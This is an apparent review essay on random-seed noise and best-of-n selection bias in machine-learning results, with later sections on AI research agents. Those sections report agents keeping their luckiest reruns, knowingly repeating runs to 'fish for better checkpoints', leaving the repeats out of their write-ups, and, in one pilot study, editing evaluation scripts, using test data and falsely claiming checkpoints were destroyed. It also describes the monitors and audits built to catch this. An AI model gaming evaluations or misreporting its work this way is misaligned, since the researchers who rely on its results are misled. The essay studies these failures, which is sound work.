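Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a $\sigma$ of 0.23 and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. The formula gives an expected best of 90.9% for 10,000 runs, 3.85$\sigma$ above the mean, which is close to the observed 90.83%. On ImageNet, with 50 seeds for each of three pretrained networks, $\sigma$ was about 0.1 and the best run was 0.2 to 0.3 points above average.

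Researchers don't try 10,000 seeds for a paper, but Picard argues that they can select lucky seeds without meaning to. Each time they change a model in a way that makes no real difference, they get another random score, and they keep the version that scores highest. Reviewers then select again from thousands of submissions. Picard concludes that many published vision results are probably overstated, but doesn't claim that most of the methods fail.

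The run with the best test score is usually not a better model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) compared how much networks vary on one test set with how much they would vary on unlimited new examples. For fully trained networks, the variance on new examples was 20 times smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.033 points. Most of the winning seed's advantage is therefore specific to the examples in that test set. After very short training, the standard deviation on new examples was much larger, at 0.52 points, which may matter for loops built on five-minute runs.

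Fine-tuning on small datasets is much noisier. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 2,100 times across four tasks, changing only the random seeds for the last layer's starting weights and the data order. On RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best run scored 77.3% on the validation set, about 7 points above the published scores for the same model. On the paraphrase task MRPC, the best run beat the published scores of three newer models.

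The standard deviation was 6.9 points on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, and 0.28 points on a sentiment task with 67,000. On the small datasets, some runs failed, doing little better than always giving the most common answer. Scores like these don't follow a normal distribution, so the values of $\kappa_n$ don't apply, and a researcher has to compute the expected maximum from the scores themselves.

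For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings on a simulated running robot, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms, and a significance test gave p = 0.0016. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so some divisions will look extreme. But a researcher with only five runs per method can't tell whether a difference between methods arose by the same kind of chance. Henderson and colleagues also found papers that reported the top few runs from a larger number.

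In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran each of five algorithms 100 times on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games. Most papers had used three or five runs, but Agarwal and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 were needed to measure the usual summary score, the median over games, reliably.

Agarwal and colleagues also measured the effect of taking a maximum. The paper introducing the algorithm CURL had reported the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored CURL's baseline the same way, it scored far higher than CURL. The paper introducing another algorithm, SUNRISE, had used the best of eight hyperparameter settings for each game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this for the baseline with a dummy hyperparameter that had no effect. Picking the best dummy setting reproduced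 much of SUNRISE's improvement.

One defence of reporting the maximum is that users can also run an algorithm ten times and keep the best result. Agarwal and colleagues reply that this is a different algorithm, and that evaluating it requires repeating the whole ten-run procedure several times. The baseline would also have to be run ten times, with the best result kept.

Sources of luck other than the seed also affect results. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source at a time on five tasks, with 200 runs for each source within training. Resampling the data caused the most variation. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as changing the weights. Overall, the variation was about as large as the typical published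 improvement.

Bouthillier and colleagues simulated what happens when researchers compare two methods with one run each and accept any gain at least as large as those in typical papers. This procedure found a false improvement in about 10% of comparisons between equal methods and missed about 75% of the improvements worth finding.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers give $\sigma$ for several stages of language-model work. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) trained its baseline five times and tested it on six benchmarks. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) re-tested finished models on the 30 problems of AIME'24, changing only the seed that controls how they pick words. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*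 (2026) re-ran unchanged systems on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The last column of the table below shows each $\sigma$ multiplied by 1.54.

| Source | What it repeated | σ | Average excess of the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | Training, measured by loss | 0.0082 | 0.013 |
| *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* | Training, six benchmarks | 0.18 to 0.55 points | 0.3 to 0.8 points |
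| *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* | Evaluation, AIME'24 | 0.7 to 1.2 points | 1.1 to 1.8 points |
| *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* | Unchanged systems, ARC-AGI-2 | 1.94 points | 3.0 points |

On ARC-AGI-2, five runs of one system scored between 27.8% and 34.4%. A researcher who used the worst run as the baseline, then made a change that had no effect and ran the system again, could easily have reported a gain of five points.

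Long training runs vary less between seeds when the measure is loss. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model three times on a trillion tokens (word fragments), and the validation losses differed by at most 0.064%. If loss falls with compute at the slowest rate consistent with the optimizer studies, a little over 1% more compute would produce the same difference. Three runs may understate the spread, but seed noise is very unlikely to explain the 10 to 40% speedups that the optimizer groups disagreed about.

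Some gains clearly exceed the noise. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web text by training five small models on each version. The worst model trained on the paper's version beat the best model trained on the rival version. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance once in 252 comparisons.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), re-running the same fine-tuning recipe with new seeds changed the score by about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. The team had been reporting differences too small to tell apart from noise.

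### Why fixing the seed doesn't help

Researchers often fix the seed so that others can reproduce a result, but this doesn't show whether the result was lucky. It also doesn't hold luck constant between two methods, because adding a layer or changing the learning rate makes the same seed lead to different training, so the result is in effect a new random draw. A loop that keeps a change whenever the score improves therefore still selects for lucky draws, even with a fixed seed.

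*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) gives an example of seed noise that looked like a real effect. With the seed fixed at 42, the error fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, which seemed to show that more data helped. The team then ran three fresh seeds at each of the four data sizes. The average error at each size was between 0.0397 and 0.0407, with no trend.

Fixing only part of the randomness removes little of the noise. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, $\sigma$ was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Even fixing every seed often doesn't make runs repeatable, because graphics processors can add numbers in different orders and give slightly different results. Agarwal and colleagues ran one algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation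 between the two sets of scores. Language models' outputs vary even at temperature 0, which is meant to make them always choose the most likely word. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 coding tasks switched between pass and fail from one run to the next at that setting.

Averaging more runs doesn't correct for a choice they all share, such as one data split or one tuned setting. If runs with that choice in common have variance $V$ and correlation $\rho$, Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of the average of $k$ runs as

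$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

As $k$ grows, the first term vanishes but the second approaches $\rho V$. With $\rho$ = 0.3, even a thousand runs are only about as informative as three independent ones. In the experiments, runs that differed only in their starting weights were never more informative than about two fully independent runs. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search was much more informative, and 100 runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when each run had its own search.

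In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) calls using a fixed seed for replication risky, and reports risky uses of seeds in more than half of 85 language-processing papers. Bethard accepts trying several seeds as part of tuning, which seems reasonable if the baseline gets as many seeds.

### Choosing by validation score

A researcher can choose the best run by its validation score and report that run's test score. This is much less harmful than choosing on the test set, because a run that was lucky on the validation data may not be lucky on the test data. If the two scores have a correlation of $\rho$ across runs and are roughly normal, the reported test score exceeds the mean by about

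$$\rho\,\kappa_n\,\sigma$$

When the run is chosen by its test score, $\rho$ = 1. For Lample and colleagues' program, Reimers and Gurevych measured a rank correlation of 0.229 between validation and test scores. With ten runs, choosing by validation score would therefore add about 0.35$\sigma$, or 0.06 points, compared with 0.27 points for choosing by test score. The run with the best validation score got 90.31% on the test set, near the bottom of the range, while the run with the second-best validation score got 91.00%.

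The remaining bias favours whichever method had more runs. Some of it may come from a model that is slightly better, but it isn't evidence of a better method, since the baseline could have gained the same way from the same number of runs.

The validation score itself keeps its whole bias, so it makes a poor headline figure. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, a published tool that improves a model's instructions, on a task of sorting bank customers' questions. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's own score showed an improvement of 18.8 points. On 600 unused questions the improvement was 1.2 points. (The GEPA paper reports results on separate test sets, so this doesn't refute its claims.)

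The same bias builds up on a competition leaderboard when entrants submit repeatedly. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed publishing a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, which gives entrants less information about small accidental gains.

### Expected performance at each tuning budget

Most papers don't report how many trials were run to get a score. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, checked 50 papers from a language-processing conference and found that only 10% gave the number of hyperparameter trials. They proposed replacing the single best score with a curve showing the best model's expected score after $n$ trials.

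The curve needs no extra experiments. A researcher runs one random search of $N$ trials and keeps every validation score. If $\hat{P}(V\le v)$ is the share of trials that scored $v$ or less, the expected best of $n$ trials is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left(\hat{P}(V\le v)^n - \hat{P}(V<v)^n\right)$$

If four trials scored 78, 80, 81 and 83, the formula gives their average, 80.5, for $n$ = 1. For $n$ = 2, it weights the scores by 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, which gives 81.5. A paper that reported 83 after four trials could add that someone who can run only two should expect a best score of about 81.5.

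Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula's estimate is slightly too low. This is because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Averaging over pairs of different trials gives 81.8 in this example.

Comparing two methods fairly means reading both curves at the same $n$, and the ranking can change as $n$ grows. On a sentiment task in *Show Your Work*, logistic regression, a simple linear method, did better than a neural network for budgets under ten trials, but the network did better for larger ones. Dodge and Gururangan's team also looked at a 2018 comparison of four models for judging whether one sentence supports another. The simplest baseline needed about 2 trials to match its published score, and the proposed model needed about 20. With larger budgets, every model did substantially better than its published score,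 and the best model depended on the budget.

Even without a curve, readers can decide the comparison from the tuning budgets if the method with the smaller budget wins, because tuning that method more would not reverse the result.

Giving each method the same number of trials is still not perfectly fair. Search ranges for a popular method benefit from years of other people's experience, as Rendle and colleagues' ranges did with the Netflix Prize, and one trial may take far more compute for one method than for another. The curves are also imprecise at large budgets. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) derived confidence bands for them and recommended the median best score over the average. In an example with 48 trials in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), such bands became uninformative beyond a budget of eight trials. The 2025 paper's method can extend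 them further, but only by assuming a particular shape for the scores near the best settings.

By the same reasoning, a fair baseline for a research loop is the expected best of the same number of independent attempts. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compared its loops with the expected best of 15 independent attempts. The loops clearly beat this baseline on the score they were optimizing, but on the fuller evaluation, the best independent attempt scored 0.876 and the best output of the most successful loop scored 0.874.

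### What cheap re-runs can buy

When a training run takes a week, a researcher may have to report a single run, but if it takes five minutes, forty runs fit into an afternoon. Averaging all forty gives a score with a typical error of 0.16$\sigma$, while reporting only the best one gives a score that is on average 2.16$\sigma$ too high. This overstatement grows with the number of runs, even though the average becomes more accurate.

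The maximum also looks reliable. Across repeats of the whole procedure, the best of 100 runs has a standard deviation of only about 0.43$\sigma$, less than half that of a single run. A second team that copies the procedure will get nearly the same inflated number and may think it has confirmed the gain.

How many runs does a real gain need? Under the usual conventions (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true gain), the number per method is about

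$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the size of the gain. A gain as large as $\sigma$ needs 16 runs of each method, and a gain half that size needs about 63. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, puts the requirement at 16 seeds per method for a gain of five points and about 100 for two points. Those numbers imply a $\sigma$ of around five points, so many published gains of two points in that field rest on far too few runs.

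An estimate of $\sigma$ from three runs is unreliable. *CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, repeated each experiment 20 times. On two tasks the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three happened to give similar results.

Large models are too expensive to train repeatedly, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation between the last few saved versions of a single run. *What Broke & Why* warns against putting that figure into the formula, because variation within a run isn't the same as variation between runs. The figure could still serve as a rough guide if someone has compared the two on smaller models.

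Picking the best run in a search is still reasonable if the reported score comes from new runs. With 60 runs, a researcher could use 40 to search and then run the winner and the baseline ten times each with fresh seeds. The difference between the two ten-run averages has a typical error of 0.45$\sigma$, or 0.18 points if $\sigma$ is 0.4, and the search no longer biases it. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) builds this into its agent framework, which measures $\sigma$ on the baseline before the search, re-runs the best result with new seeds and reports the new average. A result counts as the new best only if that average beats the baseline by at least two noise units.

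Hu and Tang's results also support changing how the gain is reported rather than how the search is run. Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a change did no better than keeping any change that raised the score, and some rejected real improvements. But scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions the search had not used removed the bias in the reported gain, on average, and took a tenth of the resources of the search. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred unused questions.

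## What agents' run logs show about noise and seed selection

An agent's run log contains the failed runs and repeats that a results table leaves out, and often the agent's written reasons for starting them. Readers can use the log to distinguish three behaviours that produce the same false gain. An agent may misread noise, mistaking a lucky score for an improvement. It may knowingly select on noise by repeating a run because the next score could be higher. It may also leave the repeats out of its report.

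A checker can find misread results by comparing the agent's conclusions with the logged scores, and omitted runs by comparing the write-up with the list of runs. It is harder to show that the agent knowingly selected which runs to report, because the log has to contain the agent's reasons as well as its actions.

### Checking an agent's verdicts against the results

*Open-Endedness Bench* is a method for scoring research logs. The paper applies it to 119 agent runs, all recorded earlier for other benchmarks. Of these, 91 came from PostTrainBench, where an agent had ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small language model for a particular test. Another 20 came from Chip-Bench, where the agent improved a hardware design that a hidden grader would score. The other eight came from the nanoGPT speedrun, where the agent tried to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few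 steps as possible.

The method turns a log into counts as follows:

1. Code splits the log into steps. Each step has the agent's action, the output that came back, and any notes the agent wrote.
2. A language model reads five steps at a time and picks out the agent's statements and experiments. It has to quote the log for each one, and code discards any item whose quote doesn't appear there word for word.
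3. The same model answers closed questions, such as whether an experiment tests a particular statement. It answers each question three times, and the majority counts.
4. Code links the statements to the experiments and does the counting. Only the output of something the agent ran can support or contradict a statement.

An experiment has a verdict if the agent read the result and said what it showed. Agents gave a verdict they never withdrew on 85% of speedrun experiments, 37% of the 6,115 PostTrainBench experiments and 24% of Chip-Bench experiments. Checking a verdict also requires the true result of every experiment, which only six speedrun runs and ten Chip-Bench runs logged. The finding that 16 to 29% of claimed improvements are real therefore comes from 460 experiments in 16 of the 119 runs, none of them from PostTrainBench.

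The table shows the outcomes of the 310 speedrun and 150 Chip-Bench experiments. An improvement counts as real if it beat the run's best earlier result.

| How the agent read the result | Speedrun: real improvement | Speedrun: later experiment built on it | Chip-Bench: real improvement | Chip-Bench: later experiment built on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an improvement | 16% | 91% | 29% | 52% |
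| As no improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No verdict | 3% | 33% | 31% | 51% |

On the speedrun, results that agents called improvements were about 16 times as likely to be real improvements as results they rejected. But most of the claimed improvements were still false. *Open-Endedness Bench* attributes this to noise, because rerunning the same configuration changes the loss by more than most changes to the configuration do.

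On Chip-Bench, the results that agents called improvements were real no more often than those they said nothing about, so the agents' verdicts were almost useless. Seed noise may not be the reason. The agents couldn't see the grader and had to judge their designs by other means, so they could have been wrong even without noise.

When few ideas work, most apparent gains are false, so the figure of 16% is not as bad as it sounds. If 5% of an agent's ideas work and a quarter of the useless ones also look good in a single run, only about 17% of its claimed improvements are real. A human researcher who judged every idea from one run would probably do no better.

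The check is also imperfect. An agent that calls a result better may mean better than the version it just modified, but the check counts the claim as false if an earlier run scored higher. The check counts a claim as true if the score beat the run's best, even though that score may have been lucky. The 1% for rejected results is especially hard to interpret, because an idea that lost through an unlucky run would look correctly rejected.

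False wins matter more in an agent's loop than in a single paper because the agent uses them to decide what to do next. On the speedrun, 194 of the 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on a false win. Some of these follow-ups may still have been useful, since a harmless change to the training code doesn't stop the next idea from working. But the agent uses part of its budget refining changes that do nothing, and the final recipe includes changes that didn't improve the result.

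Even the number of real wins is a poor measure of progress. On Chip-Bench, agents' fourth and later tries at one idea made up 36% of experiments and won slightly more often than the first three tries (33% against 28%), but contributed only 10% of the total gain. On the speedrun, the first try at each idea brought 72% of the gain. Across the benchmarks, runs that tested more new ideas in their second half tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.53. This doesn't show that testing more ideas raises scores, because an agent whose ideas are working may simply have more of them. When one model ran the same task twice, the higher-scoring run tested more new ideas in its second half in 11 of 16 pairs, which would happen by chance about one time in ten.

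### Three cases of keeping the luckiest rerun

*Open-Endedness Bench* also counts instances of reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Its rules forbid choosing a seed by score. It reports 36 instances among six models on the five PostTrainBench tasks where any agent broke a rule. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for 24 of these, 22 of which involved writing training data from the test questions.

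The two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, mainly used seed selection. In three of their four instances, the agent reran one recipe under other seeds and kept the best-scoring result. The reported rates per run imply that the two models together had about 20 runs on these tasks. If the three cases came from three different runs, the true rate of seed selection could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38% of runs. Three cases are too few to show that OpenAI's models prefer this method, let alone to estimate how often agents in general select seeds.

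These cases also don't show that the agents knew they were doing anything wrong. The reward-hacking measure uses only the agent's actions, so it can detect a rerun followed by a choice but not what the agent was thinking. PostTrainBench's own auditors had independently judged 90 of the runs, but they were looking for test questions in the training data and for forbidden models, so their rulings can't confirm the seed cases.

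Seed selection can be legitimate when the goal is to produce a trained model, as it is in PostTrainBench. Training several models and keeping the one with the best validation score is a reasonable way to get a good one. A checker can tell from the log whether the agent chose by validation score or by test score, but the rule against seed selection has to specify which of these it forbids.

### InnovationEval and the runs that added only luck

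InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, provides better evidence about what agents know. It measures whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers published after the model's training cutoff. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test's early results.

The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time. They had to develop a new technique for improving a pretrained model and beat a strong baseline with it. They had no internet access and had to do the whole project, from finding ideas to coding, running and interpreting the experiments.

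Neither model came close to SDPO. When progress stalled, both started repeating near-identical training runs and used the repeats for best-of-*n* selection instead of averaging them. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognised this would falsely inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

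This is much stronger evidence of knowing selection than a rerun in an action log. An agent that had misread noise would have believed that one of the repeats was better for a reason, but Fable 5 wrote that the only reason was the chance of a better draw. Owen and Bye still consider it unclear how far the behaviour reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. An agent could understand that repeats raise the score and still think the task permits them, but that doesn't affect whether the reported gain should be believed.

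After the corrections, Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the gain within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that the model had access to. The fall from 35% to 15% is not the size of the selection effect, because it includes the penalty for slower training.

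InnovationEval has so far used one human technique, and its finding about repeated runs comes from only two models, so it can't show how often agents do this. The finding matters because the two models came from different companies and both repeated runs when they were failing at a hard problem. Most agents in published evaluations work on tasks where some improvement is fairly easy to find, which may give them less reason to repeat runs in the hope of a lucky result.

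### What the agents' write-ups left out

The agents' reports included little of this. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats in passing, and only for some of its metrics. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them. Both agents described their techniques in detail, although the techniques had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. They had similar problems with disclosure:

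| Model | What it did | What its write-up left out or overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Repeated near-identical runs; its method brought no gain | Mentioned the repeats briefly, for some metrics only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Repeated near-identical runs; drew on earlier methods | Did not mention the repeats |
| GPT-6 Astra | Based its method on a partial version of SDPO | Did not mention SDPO or any earlier work it used |
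| Fable 5.1 | Tried SDPO, then gave it up after several bad results | Presented as its main novelty a change that contributed little |

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model in the test. It clearly knew of the SDPO method, because it had searched the starting code for that name. But knowing the method was not enough for the agents to implement it well. Neither newer model matched the original paper's score, and Fable 5 didn't match it in a separate experiment even though it received the paper's text.

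Owen and Bye note that the write-ups contained no outright falsehoods. They left out repeated runs, an omission that is harder for a reviewer to catch from the text than a false number. Such omissions are also normal in human papers, few of which give the number of hyperparameter trials. With an agent, however, anyone who has the log can count the runs and compare the total with the report, which is rarely possible for a human paper.

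An agent can knowingly select its best result and still disclose that it did so. If Fable 5 had written that it trained the same recipe many times and was reporting the best result, readers could have discounted the score or asked for the average. An agent that honestly mistook noise for an improvement could still mislead readers by omitting how many configurations it had tried, so a checker who finds an omission shouldn't assume the agent was hiding something.

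### A speedrun that gives no reward for one lucky run

The same two models behaved very differently in another study. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect recorded 153 runs by 18 models on the nanoGPT speedrun, the task on which *Open-Endedness Bench* had found so many false wins. Each run used eight graphics processors and lasted up to eight days. The agents had no internet access and started from a training recipe that takes 3,290 steps to reach a validation loss of 3.28. The best recipe by human researchers takes 2,600.

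An agent can test ideas however it likes, but a new record has to pass a fixed procedure:

1. A script trains the recipe eight times, on eight seeds that the agent can't change.
2. The script saves the exact code and all eight losses.
3. A checking program, which the agent also can't change, accepts the record only if the average loss is below 3.27859.

The margin below 3.28 is there to rule out luck. Prime Intellect puts the chance of passing by luck alone at roughly one in a thousand. For an average of eight runs, this implies that

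$$3.09 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 0.00141, \qquad \text{so } \sigma \approx 0.0013$$

where 3.09 is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds once in a thousand draws. A recipe change that lowers the loss by 0.001 is therefore smaller than the seed noise, and by the usual formula it would take about 27 runs of each version to detect it reliably. This explains why an agent that judges by single runs will claim so many false improvements on this task.

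Prime Intellect's rule is stricter than the public speedrun leaderboard's. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps to pass Prime Intellect's check, but the leaderboard had accepted it at 3,250. Several of the weaker models finished only 50 to 60 steps below the starting recipe, which is not much more than the 40-step difference between the two rules.

Prime Intellect introduced the restrictions because agents in earlier runs had abused the choice of how many samples to use in the significance test. An agent that chooses how many runs to include can keep adding them until the average happens to pass. Fixing the number at eight prevents this. Agents had also stopped runs much too early. In the new study, a separate language model monitored every run, checking hourly for cheating. After hundreds of reports with no cases, Prime Intellect turned the monitor off and checked for cheating when it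 reviewed progress or exported the logs.

Some selection is still possible because the eight seeds are the same every time and an agent can submit as many recipes as it wants. If it submitted 100 useless variants whose true loss was exactly 3.28, the chance that at least one would pass would be $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 10%. A final test on fresh seeds would correct for this. The large gains are not in doubt, though: Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, 82% of the way from the starting recipe to the human record.

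Fable 5 had the best result on the speedrun but no real result in InnovationEval, where it repeated runs for luck. GPT-5.6 Sol also made real progress on the speedrun, reaching 3,042 steps. One possible reason is the speedrun's rules, under which a lucky single run was worth nothing. Another is the difficulty of the task, since an agent that keeps finding real improvements has little reason to select on noise. The two studies differ in both respects, so they can't show which mattered more. But they make it unlikely that the models select on noise because they don't understand it.

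### Agents that measured the noise themselves

The speedrun's instructions included an estimate of the seed noise that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of relying on this estimate. Most of these runs ranked near the top. Better models may both measure noise and have better ideas, so the measurement may not explain the better results, but there are good reasons to think it helped.

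In 42 runs, the agent also found that training the same recipe twice with the same seed gives slightly different losses, and that this variation, which comes from the graphics processors, is much smaller than the variation between seeds. Prime Intellect had left this out on purpose. Several agents then redesigned their experiments to compare recipes on a shared seed, which according to Prime Intellect let them detect smaller differences with the same compute.

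That advantage depends on a condition which the small rerun noise doesn't guarantee. A shared seed helps only if a seed that is lucky for one recipe is also lucky for the other. If the two scores have a correlation of $\rho$ across seeds, the variance of their difference is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

A comparison on shared seeds needs a fifth as many runs as one on separate seeds when $\rho$ = 0.8, but just as many when $\rho$ = 0, which can happen after a large change to the recipe. Small changes to an optimizer may well leave $\rho$ high, but an agent should measure it by running both recipes on several shared seeds.

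The better agents also used their budget carefully, testing borderline results on three seeds and running eight only when a record seemed likely given their own estimate of the noise. After adding a new component to the recipe, they removed the older ones one at a time to see which still helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a later change had made them useless. Rechecking older components removes some of the false wins that accumulate when an agent builds on results it has judged itself.

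Misreading noise can also make an agent reject a good idea. Weaker models abandoned whole groups of ideas after one seed, or discarded small gains because none was big enough to set a record alone. Some treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea, and Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique this way. The stronger models went back to ideas that had failed earlier. Opus 5 retuned one optimizer setting after its recipe had changed, which led to a new record. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes, each of which had made results worse on its own, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

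Strong models also sometimes rejected ideas on weak evidence. Kimi K3 used a small simulation to find better coefficients for the step in which the Muon optimizer evens out the strong and weak directions of an update. The new coefficients were almost perfect in the simulation, but in training they reached a loss of 3.28895, compared with 3.28684 for the standard ones, and K3 dropped the idea. The difference of 0.0021 is barely more than the 0.0018 by which two unrelated runs typically differ. The result is stronger evidence if both runs used the same seed, but K3 could have checked it with a second pair of runs, which would have taken little extra compute.

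Prime Intellect's ranking of the models also involves selection. The company launched at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising. The study discloses this and reports that two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart at the 24-hour mark. The records are valid because each one passed the check. But Opus 5 reached 2,920 steps and Kimi K3 reached 2,930, and a ten-step gap between the best of a few runs is no evidence that one model is the better researcher.

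### An agent that asked for more seeds

Agents in the speedrun at least had instructions that identified noise as a problem and a strict test to pass. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) reports careful behaviour under a much laxer rule. A research agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 redesigned a system in which a second language model writes programs for simulated games. In one game, ten players share an orchard where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, and whoever cleans it gives up some reward. In some runs, the agent's task was to raise the total reward of the worst-off player.

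Each seed here fixes the random events in a game. The agent found that one configuration could score 295 on one set of five seeds and 100 on another. It raised the number of seeds to eight and then to twelve. If the games are independent, using twelve seeds instead of five reduces the typical error of an average by about a third.

The instructions explicitly allowed the agent to change the evaluation seeds, and it used this freedom to make the scores more reliable rather than to look for a set that gave 295. Gallego inspected the final systems from all 12 runs and found no sign that the agent had fitted them to particular seeds. An inspection of final systems might miss a lucky choice made along the way, but in the orchard game, picking the best program accounts for only part of the gain. The kept programs reached an efficiency of 3.1 to 3.2, and the average over all the programs the second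 model wrote during a step still rose to between 2.5 and 3.0. The original system's averages were 0.86 and 1.93, depending on which model wrote the programs.

The agent rarely took this kind of care. Only three of the 100 recorded iterations repeated an unchanged configuration to see how much the score varied. The acceptance rule kept any change that raised the score at all, and the agent kept 47 changes. By the arithmetic for keep-if-better loops, it would have kept about 20 even if none of the changes had any effect. The study used only one model as the researcher, so it shows that an agent can respond sensibly to noise but not how often agents do.

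Designers can build this response into the system instead of hoping for it. In *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), a team of agents shares one record of the best model so far. When a new result beats that model by less than the measured noise, an agent has to confirm the gain on a second seed before the team adopts it. This check takes little compute and stops many false wins from becoming the starting point for everyone's next experiment, but it is a fairly weak test. A useless change has a 50% chance of beating an average score once and a 25% chance of doing so twice, so a team that tries many small changes will still adopt some that do nothing. Prime Intellect's eight runs and fixed margin reduce that chance to about one in a thousand, but require four times as many training runs per claim.

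## How agents' gains hold up against reproduced and tuned baselines

Repeated runs and a strict margin, like those in Prime Intellect's speedrun, can largely rule out luck but not a poorly tuned starting model. A few groups have tested agents the way the reality checks tested human papers, by first running the old methods properly.

The most direct test is AGENT4SCI, from *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026). An agent receives a published scientific benchmark with its paper, code and data, and tries to beat the best published model. The 20 benchmarks cover 11 sciences and contain 25 tasks, such as forecasting forest carbon, finding dead trees in aerial photographs and predicting how electricity flows through a grid.

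### Gaming on the original code

In a pilot study, the team let agents work directly with the code and data that the original researchers had released. With this access, agents severely gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks. They tested on only a favourable part of the test set, used test data to choose settings, edited the evaluation script and hard-coded the final outputs. Some claimed that an accident had destroyed the real checkpoints.

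Not all of this need be deliberate. Scientific repositories often lack a clear metric, a fixed data split or a complete training script, and an agent under orders to raise a score may fill those gaps in whatever way raises it. The team therefore prepared every benchmark by hand and split each run between three agents:

1. Researchers run the best published model and compare the result with the paper. They admit the benchmark only if the two match or they can trace the difference to a change in the setup.
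2. They fix the division into training, validation and test data, and put the test data in a separate container that the working agent can't reach.
3. The working agent gets the reproduced model, eight H200 graphics processors and 12 hours. Its instructions ask it to improve the metric and forbid any use of test data.
4. A second agent runs the submitted model on the test data with a standard script.
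5. A third agent reads the logs and code, looking for gaming or other misconduct.

The third agent flagged none of the 80 main runs (four agents on 20 benchmarks), but the true rate of detectable gaming could still be as high as about 4%. The protocol changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the comparison with the pilot which change stopped the gaming, though an agent that can't reach the test data has far fewer ways to cheat.

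A result can pass the audit even if the comparison was unfair. The auditing agent looked for leaked test data, altered evaluation scripts, fabricated results and signs of intent to cheat. On the forest-carbon benchmark, one agent beat a single model by combining the predictions of 14 models of the same type (an ensemble), without breaking any rules.

### Published scores and reproduced scores

Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the reproduced baselines by 10.4% on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.8%, and GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex program, by 4.4%. On every benchmark, at least one of the four beat the baseline.

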